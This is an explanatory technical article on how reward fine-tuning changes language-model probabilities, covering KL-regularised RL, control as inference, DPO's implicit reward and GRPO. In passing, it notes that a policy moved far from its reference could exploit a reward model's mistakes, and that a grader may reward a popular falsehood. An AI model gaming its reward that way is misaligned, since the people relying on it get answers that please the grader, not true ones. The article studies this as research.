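# Reading fine-tuned language model log-probabilities as soft Q-values and implicit rewards

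## What the probabilities mean before and after fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train a base model to predict text from the internet, books and other sources. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further to give answers that people prefer or that pass some check. The fine-tuned model still outputs probabilities that add up to 1, but what they mean may change.

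A base model's probabilities are forecasts of text. For a fine-tuned model, the theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) supports reading the change that fine-tuning made to an answer's log-probability as a measure of how much reward the answer earns. Researchers call this quantity an implicit reward. The related quantity for a single step within an answer is a soft Q-value, which counts the reward that follows from taking the step. This matters in practice because many people use a model's probabilities to judge how sure it is, and on this reading a fine-tuned model's probabilities partly reflect reward, not only confidence.

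### From logits to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides the network into two parts. A large "backbone" turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation. A matrix with one row per token then converts that list into one score per token, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

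$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(z_{v'})}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels, so only differences between logits affect them. For example, if tokens A and B have logits of 0.405 and 0, and every other token has negligible probability, A gets a probability of about 0.6 and B about 0.4. Logits of 100.405 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

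Temperature is a setting that the developer or user chooses when generating text. The software divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T=2$, the split of 0.6 and 0.4 flattens to 0.55 and 0.45. At $T=0.25$, it sharpens to 0.84 and 0.16, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. The network is the same in every case, so any claim about what the probabilities mean has to specify the temperature. The usual choice is $T=1$, which leaves the logits unchanged.

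Most answers run to several tokens. The model generates one, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution and continues until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the answer tokens before token $t$. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02 in natural logarithms. Adding a token can never raise the log-probability, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

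The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses it for both the distribution over whole answers and the distribution over the next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the logit as a function of both. This vocabulary also applies to a base model, which is a policy even though nobody has yet trained it for reward.

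### What a base model predicts

Base models are trained with teacher forcing, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes from the way the model later generates text. At each position in a training text, the model receives the true preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have generated, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of the true next token. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative of that log-probability, averaged over the training texts.

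Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a context is followed by A 60% of the time and by B 40% of the time, and the model gives A the probability $q$. The average loss is then $-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$, which reaches its minimum of 0.67 at $q=0.6$. The loss rises to 0.98 at $q=0.9$ and to 1.85 at $q=0.99$, because the model incurs a large loss whenever B appears.

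The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, that minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, because the two differ only by a constant. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So with enough data and a large enough network, a base model's probability for a continuation approaches the frequency with which that continuation follows the same context in the kind of text the model was trained on.

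How often text mentions an event can differ from how often the event happens. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, while people who write about coin tosses mention heads in 80% of their sentences. A perfect predictor of text would give "heads" a probability of 0.8, but a reader who wants the chance of heads needs 0.6. If each guess is scored only as correct or incorrect, the best policy is to answer "heads" with probability 1. That policy is right on 60% of tosses, whereas matching the true distribution by answering "heads" 60% of the time is right on only 52%.

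The probabilities of statements in text would match the probabilities of events only if text consisted of accurate reports, with each event reported in proportion to how often it occurs. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, which makes sense if writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The probabilities also differ because the same event can be reported in different words. For example, a model divides its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". In simple cases a researcher can add up the probabilities of the different phrasings, but it is not clear which outcome a phrase like "probably heads" should count towards.

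The probabilities also depend on the prompt. If it asks for a prediction of the toss, the text that normally follows is somebody's best guess, so even a pure predictor of text may correctly assign almost all the probability to heads. The text that normally follows can also be of poor quality. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* points out that models tend to continue buggy programs with more buggy code. This is of little help to a programmer, though it is a reasonable forecast of the rest of the file, and failures of this kind sometimes get worse as models become better at prediction.

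A base model's output is evidence about the world only through what people write. A credence is directly about the world, because it is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a proposition is true. Calibration applies to a collection of answers. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the day ahead. Researchers can measure calibration before and after fine-tuning, but they have to infer credences.

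A model can also state a probability in words or digits in its answer, and this may differ from its token probabilities. Wagner and Abend argue that, unless a developer trains a separate estimator, only the stated probability is a sound source of probabilities for events.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Marks warns that the loss should count only the assistant's turns in a conversation, and reports that almost every project he supervises mistakenly trains on the user's turns too. The model is meant to answer queries, not write them. After SFT, the probabilities are still forecasts of text, but of text that a careful demonstrator would write. Selecting the examples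 has already introduced a preference, which Wang and colleagues describe as an implicit reward.

Reward-based tuning changes the objective itself. A reward is a number $r(x,y)$ that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the standard objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which this stage starts, usually one that has gone through SFT. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, because rewards attach to single responses and not to distributions. A training step shows the difference from prediction clearly. In pretraining, every token of the text gets the same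 upward push on its log-probability. Here the model generates its own responses, and the push on each is proportional to $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, so it depends on the reward and on how far the response's probability has already moved.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to raise the expected score minus the KL penalty. This takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four networks loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the reward still to come. The reward measures approval, and people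 may approve of an answer for its tone or politeness as well as its truth.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical link between a reward and its optimal policy, which lets the developer write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. The implicit reward is built into the loss, which uses $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model as the answer's score.

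Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a check. In mathematics the final answer must match the known one, and in programming the code must pass its tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed in 2025 that rewarding only the final outcome could bring out long chains of reasoning in a base model without supervised examples of reasoning. In RLVR the reward depends on whether a response is correct, but not on whether the model assigns it the right probability, so the best policy for the coin is again to answer "heads" every time.

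### The dispute over "goodness"

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In early 2023, a reader who thought that fine-tuning made models harder to interpret wrote in the comments that a tuned model's distribution "no longer represents probabilities, but some 'goodness' relative to the fine-tuning". On this view, a token with a higher number is a better continuation in some opaque sense, but not necessarily a more probable one. The commenter said the same of supervised fine-tuning, and concluded that nobody knows what a chat model optimises for, though everybody knows this about a base model.

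A participant who had defended RLHF elsewhere in the discussion replied that the commenter had confused what a model was optimised *for* with what it is optimising. We know the first for both kinds of model: the base model was optimised for the prediction loss, and the tuned model for an estimate of the reward. The participant argued that we don't know the second for either: "You don't know what either model is optimizing: how would you?" The commenter answered that the guess is still safer for a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of text, than for a model tuned on a small set of judgements from possibly biased raters. Another participant found it useful to treat a tuned model as a warped predictor, whose deviations from the original predictions might in principle reveal its goals.

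The commenter's claim is too broad. Tuned outputs are still probabilities in the sense that they sum to 1 and give the rate at which the model produces each token; the dispute is over what else they measure. The claim fits SFT poorly, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. It fits reward-based tuning better, because the objective does change. Even then, by the reply's argument, training that favoured high reward does not establish that the network computes anything like an evaluation of each token, just as training on text does not establish that a base model holds beliefs about text. The probabilities that would be optimal for a given reward can be derived mathematically, but finding out whether an actual model's probabilities have that form requires measurement.

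### One question, two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each a single token. The reference model assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and the penalty strength is $\beta=0.5$. A grader gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

If the policy keeps A's probability at 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 and the penalty is zero, so the objective is 0.60. If it moves all its probability to A, the expected reward is 1 but the penalty is 0.26, so the objective is 0.74. The objective is highest, at 0.79, when the policy gives A a probability of about 0.92 and B about 0.08. A closed-form formula gives this optimum directly. There are at least three ways to interpret the 0.92.

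The fine-tuned probability of 0.92 could be a credence, meaning that fine-tuning raised the model's degree of belief in A from 0.6 to 0.92. This might happen if training on checked answers taught the model something about such questions. But the figure also depends on $\beta$. With the same grader and $\beta=1$, the optimum would be 0.80, and it is hard to see why an engineer's choice of penalty should bear on whether A is true.

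The probabilities could instead measure desirability, with A getting the higher number because it is the better answer to give. This reading fits the objective and still gives belief some role, since under a reward for correctness the better answer is the one more likely to be right. But if the grader had given A and B the same reward, the optimal policy would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, and A would still have the higher number without being a better answer than B.

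The remaining possibility is that 0.92 combines the reference model's 0.6 with the grader's reward. This accounts for both awkward cases, but an observer can no longer work out from the number alone how much came from each. If the reference model had given A and B 0.5 each and the reward gap had been 1.2 instead of 1, the result would also have been 0.92.

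## Reward fine-tuning as conditioning on success

In the example with two answers, the optimal policy gave A a probability of about 0.92. The formula that gives this number has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a prior probability on new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues from this match that tuning a language model with a reward and a KL penalty amounts to updating the reference model on the evidence that its text succeeded. The match is exact if every response has a known reward, but it does not hold if the reward is uncertain.

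### The optimal policy

Both terms of the standard objective, the expected reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The second form moves the reward inside the logarithm. The denominator there is positive, but it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, turns it into a probability distribution:

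$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its score is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

In the example, where $\beta$ is 0.5 and only A earns a reward, the formula multiplies A's probability of 0.6 by $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ to give 4.43, and leaves B's at 0.4. These sum to 4.83, so A's new probability is 4.43/4.83, or 0.917. The best score is $0.5\log 4.83=0.79$.

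Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels $Z(x)$. The reference model's odds on A are 1.5 to 1, and fine-tuning multiplies them by $\exp(1/0.5)$ to give about 11 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

### The same formula in control theory

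Control theorists found this formula before anyone applied it to language models. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies an agent that directly chooses the probabilities of what happens next. The agent incurs a cost for each state it enters, plus the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the "passive dynamics", which describe what the system would do if left alone. The optimal choice multiplies each passive probability by a "desirability", the exponential of minus the future cost, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin for which heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The best policy biases the coin until heads has a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.50, and forcing it to land tails every time costs 0.69, because the KL divergence this adds is larger than the state cost it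 avoids.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, extended the idea to whole sequences of states. They wrote the entire control cost as one KL divergence, which made finding the best control identical to computing probabilities in a statistical model. For a language model, the reference model corresponds to the passive dynamics, and the reward is a negative cost.

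Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial that brings together this work and Brian Ziebart's related work on maximum entropy methods, derives the policy from Bayes' rule. The derivation adds a variable $\mathcal{O}$ that equals 1 if the behaviour was "optimal" and 0 otherwise. "Successful" is perhaps a better word, since several responses can have a good chance of $\mathcal{O}=1$. The model assumes that this chance is the exponential of the reward:

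$$p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid x,y)=\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them achieves this without changing the result. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each response, given that it succeeded:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{O}=1)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid x,y)}{p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid x)}$$

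This is $\pi^*$ again, with the reference model as the prior and the overall chance of success in the place of $Z(x)$.

In the example, the shifted rewards are 0 for A and −1 for B, so A always succeeds and B succeeds with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses from the reference model and discards the failures. All of the roughly 600 As remain, along with about 54 of the 400 Bs, so As make up 600/654, or 0.917, of the remaining responses. This matches the optimal policy's distribution and requires no training. Korbak and colleagues point out that the simplest method of this kind is filtering, in which a system discards unacceptable responses and tries again.

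### What the posterior is about

The posterior gives the probability that the reference model would have written each response, given that the response succeeded. It is evidence about which answer is true only to the extent that success depends on truth. In the example, A's probability rose from 0.6 to 0.917 because of a grader's reward, and it would have risen just as much if A were a popular falsehood that the grader rewarded.

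By the grader's standard, the probability that A is the better answer is 1, because A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. So 0.917 is not that probability either.

The designer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing $\beta$, whereas in ordinary inference it depends on how the evidence came about. A positive medical test is strong evidence if healthy people rarely test positive, and a doctor can't make it stronger by changing a setting in the calculation. With a reward gap of 1, the evidence here multiplies the odds on A by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 1, by 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.1. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference*, which uses the inverse of $\beta$, describes optimality as "ambiguous" at one end of the scale and deterministic at the other.

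The optimal policy can also be literally a conditional distribution. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, exponentiating the reward gives back that probability, so the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. They also consider a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its target is the reference model with every cursing response removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A reward of 1 for a correct answer has no such interpretation, because the 13.5% chance of success that the calculation gives B comes from $\beta$ and not from a grader that passes 13.5% of wrong answers.

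The formula can also be read without reference to evidence. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes it as logarithmic opinion pooling, which combines the views of several experts by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. Here one "expert" is the reference model, with a weight of 1, and the other is a distribution built from the exponentiated rewards, with a weight of $1/\beta$. This description makes it clear that $\beta$ is a decision about how much influence the reward should have. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis, likewise treats RLHF as "exponential tilting", which helps users when the objective is stable and matches what they want, but reduces flexibility when objectives vary.

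### Korbak and Perez's case for the Bayesian view

For a real language model, nobody can list every possible response and compute $Z(x)$. The exact posterior may also be one that no setting of the network's parameters can reproduce. Statisticians often face this problem, and one of their solutions is variational inference: choose a family of distributions that are easy to handle, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. The search maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. In this case the bound is

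$$\log p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid x)\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective divided by $\beta$. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from the policy to the posterior, so raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues call KL-regularised tuning variational inference. They think this justifies the KL penalty, which many practitioners had used without a clear reason.

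Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or divides it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two familiar problems in reinforcement learning, insufficient exploration and a flawed reward, because collapse would still be optimal if the algorithm had explored every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied text from models tuned for translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

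Korbak and colleagues then compare KL-regularised tuning with generative distributional control, which also fits a model to a target distribution. This method minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the model, so it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Because it still gets comparable results, while maximising reward without a divergence leads to degenerate text, they infer that the divergence explains the success of RLHF and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

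Collapse onto the best answer is arguably a fault only if the user wanted variety. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right total every time, and a developer who wants ten different poems could reward the model for making them different. On this view, the KL penalty mainly keeps the policy close to ordinary text, because a policy that moved too far away might exploit the reward model's mistakes. Korbak and colleagues grant that users of translation and summarisation may care only about the single best output, but they reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

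The disagreement is about whether the reference model's distribution is worth preserving for its own sake, and the answer probably depends on the task. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the same under either description, but the Bayesian one separates two ways tuning can go wrong: the designer may specify a bad target, or training may fail to reach a good one.

### When the reward is uncertain

So far each response has had one known reward. Suppose instead that the model faces many questions it can't tell apart. A is correct for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The grader still gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model still writes A 60% of the time. Conditioning on success and maximising the KL-regularised objective now lead to different policies:

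$$p(y\mid\mathcal{O}=1)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(r/\beta)\right]\qquad\qquad\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\mathbb{E}[r]/\beta\right)$$

Conditioning averages the exponential of the reward, whereas the KL objective exponentiates the average reward. The gap between them widens as $\beta$ falls:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A after conditioning on success | Probability of A under the KL objective |
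|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| approaching 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

When $\beta$ is close to zero, only correct answers succeed. Out of 1,000 sampled responses, 600 are A and 360 of those are correct, while 400 are B and 160 of those are correct. A therefore makes up 360 of the 520 successes, or about 0.69. No value of $\beta$ gives a higher figure, because an A is at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a B. Under the KL objective, however, the best policy approaches answering A every time as the penalty shrinks, as with the biased coin, because A has an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.4 for B.

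A tuned model that almost always answers A may therefore be doing so when the odds favor A by only 60 to 40. A reader who takes "conditioning on success" literally would expect the policy to keep some of that uncertainty. A developer could get the conditional distribution by rewarding each answer with the logarithm of its probability of being correct and setting $\beta$ to 1, but a grader that marks answers right or wrong doesn't provide that reward.

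Levine's tutorial describes a more dangerous form of the same gap in problems with several steps, where the outcome of an action may depend on luck. Under exact conditioning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the logarithm of the average exponentiated future value. For example, a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise has an expected reward of −89. With $\beta=1$, its value under conditioning is $\log(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\,e^{-100})$, or about 7.7, so it ranks above a certain reward of 5. This happens because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as of actions. Given success, the gamble almost certainly gave the reward of 10. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the environment, and calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking.

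The repair is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let inference change only the policy. This is still variational inference, but over a restricted family of distributions. The ordinary average of future value replaces the logarithm of the averaged exponential, and the gamble's value returns to −89. In the example with two answers, the same restriction keeps A's chance of being correct at 60% and produces the KL objective. Korbak and colleagues' identification of tuning with variational inference therefore still holds when the reward is uncertain, but the approximation can be poor. A perfectly trained policy equals the posterior when rewards are known, but when they are uncertain it can assign a probability of 1 where the posterior assigns 0.69.

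When a model only writes text, the next state is fully determined once the model picks a token, because the token is simply added to the text. Uncertainty comes from noisy graders, questions the model can't distinguish, and tools or users whose replies it can't predict.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a different objection, which concerns the agent's uncertainty about its environment rather than random outcomes within it. Their example is an agent that can repeatedly choose among many actions. One action pays 1. Another pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. All the others pay slightly less than 1. The unknown action therefore has a 0.5 probability of being the best. The usual "RL as inference" method exponentiates expected reward, which is zero for the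 unknown action. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the method chooses that action about 0.4% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" in this framework generally bears no close relation to the agent's probability that an action is optimal.

In this problem, trying the unknown action is worthwhile because the agent loses little from one bad result and can repeat a good one. Compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start, an ideal agent loses 1.5 units of reward on average. The usual method's loss grows with the number of actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning, which averages the exponential over the agent's uncertainty and loses at most 2.2. This averaging is therefore useful while an agent is still learning, though it makes the agent reckless when it gambles on luck. KL-regularised tuning exponentiates the average, so its probabilities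 are not the model's credences about which response is best.

### How close training comes to the optimum

These results describe the optimal policy. Real training may not reach it, because it runs for a limited number of steps, estimates its updates from samples, and changes parameters that affect many responses at once. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model during RLHF. The closed-form policy does predict this pattern in a simple case. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference model, the optimal policy's expected reward is $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference model's, and its divergence from that model is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The observation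 is therefore compatible with the theory, but it is weak evidence that trained models reach the optimum, since other policies could show a similar curve.

The algorithm may also have a different optimum. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun worked out the policy this process converges to, ignoring a clipping rule that limits the size of each update. They found that GRPO's penalty acts like the KL divergence in the reverse direction. The resulting policy multiplies each reference probability by $1/(1-a/\beta)$ instead of an exponential, where $a$ measures how far the answer's normalised reward lies above the policy's average.

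For the two answers with $\beta=0.5$, Vojnovic and Yun's equations give A a probability of 0.85 with groups of two and 0.97 with very large groups, compared with 0.917 under the standard formula. Working backwards from the first two probabilities with the standard formula would give reward gaps of 0.67 and 1.46, when the true gap is 1. With groups of two, the size of the gap has no effect because the normalisation keeps only the ranking. Vojnovic and Yun show that using the ordinary KL penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation gives a result like RLHF's.

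Even a policy that matches the formula exactly can be close to collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But that probability can be so small that no user would ever see the response. With $\beta=0.01$, answer B in the example keeps a probability of about $10^{-44}$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, define a target concentrated on few responses. Under the formula, two correct answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the reference model, so a correct solution that was 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer.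 GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability. In their experiments this improved both diversity and performance.

Measurements of models tuned by RLVR fit this account. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how these models often become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. A loss of variety would produce this pattern, because repeated attempts help little if they are all alike.

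Some recent RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty. This sets $\beta$ to zero, where the formula is undefined, and all policies that always answer correctly are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which leads to outcome probabilities proportional to reward. A KL penalty can then keep the policy near the reference model without also having to prevent collapse.

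Without a penalty, how far the probabilities move depends on how long training lasts. Consider an idealised algorithm that, at each step, multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(\eta r)$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $n$ steps the policy is the reference model times $\exp(n\eta r)$, rescaled, which is the closed-form optimum with $\beta=1/(n\eta)$. With a step size of 0.01, A has a probability of 0.917 after 200 steps and 0.99997 after 1,000. The change in log-probability still tracks the reward, but its scale grows with the number of steps. In real training, an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others in ways that rescaling doesn't account for, so a model tuned without the penalty may not follow even this rule.

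## Log-probability ratios as an implicit reward

The closed-form policy gives the best probabilities for a known reward. Given the probabilities before and after tuning, the same equation also gives a reward for which the tuned model would be optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built the training method DPO on this inversion in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Later researchers measured how well the recovered reward ranks answers outside the training data.

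### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The second depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

In the example with two answers, tuning raised the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.917 and lowered that of B from 0.4 to 0.083. With $\beta=0.5$, the implicit reward of A is $0.5\log(0.917/0.6)=0.21$ and that of B is $0.5\log(0.083/0.4)=-0.79$. The grader's rewards were 1 and 0, so each implicit reward is lower than the grader's by $\beta\log Z=0.79$. The difference between the two implicit rewards is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the grader's rewards.

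Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, but DPO avoids the problem by using only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

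A gap of 0 means that raters are evenly split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the better answer, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. Since only the gap matters, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when the implicit reward replaces $r$. The probability of a preference then depends only on the two models' probabilities, and the usual method of maximising the likelihood of the data gives the DPO loss:

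$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The push is weighted by how badly the implicit rewards order the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when both rewards are zero, and falls to 0.27 when the reward of $y_w$ is higher by 1 and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model produce degenerate text.

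If 73% of raters prefer A in the example, the DPO loss is lowest when A has a probability of 0.917, the same optimum as under the grader. But if every rater prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the implicit reward depends on when training stopped. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), describes an alternative, identity preference optimization, which trains towards a fixed gap for this reason.

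The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one reward function explains all the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences can form cycles and that raters differ. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, although raters have a clear preference in every pair.

### Differences, levels and raw probabilities

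Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Comparisons therefore fix the differences between answers to one prompt, but they leave the overall level open. DPO settles the level by convention, because the tuned probabilities have to sum to 1. The table shows the effect for three questions on which A always earns 1 and B earns 0, with $\beta=0.5$:

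| Reference probability of A | Tuned probability of A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.98 |

A has the same reward in every row, but its implicit reward falls from 0.86 to 0.02 because tuning can only slightly raise the probability of an answer the model already gives 95% of the time. An implicit reward near zero means that tuning left the answer's probability roughly unchanged, and the answer may still be excellent. For the same reason, a higher implicit reward on one question than on another is not evidence of a better answer.

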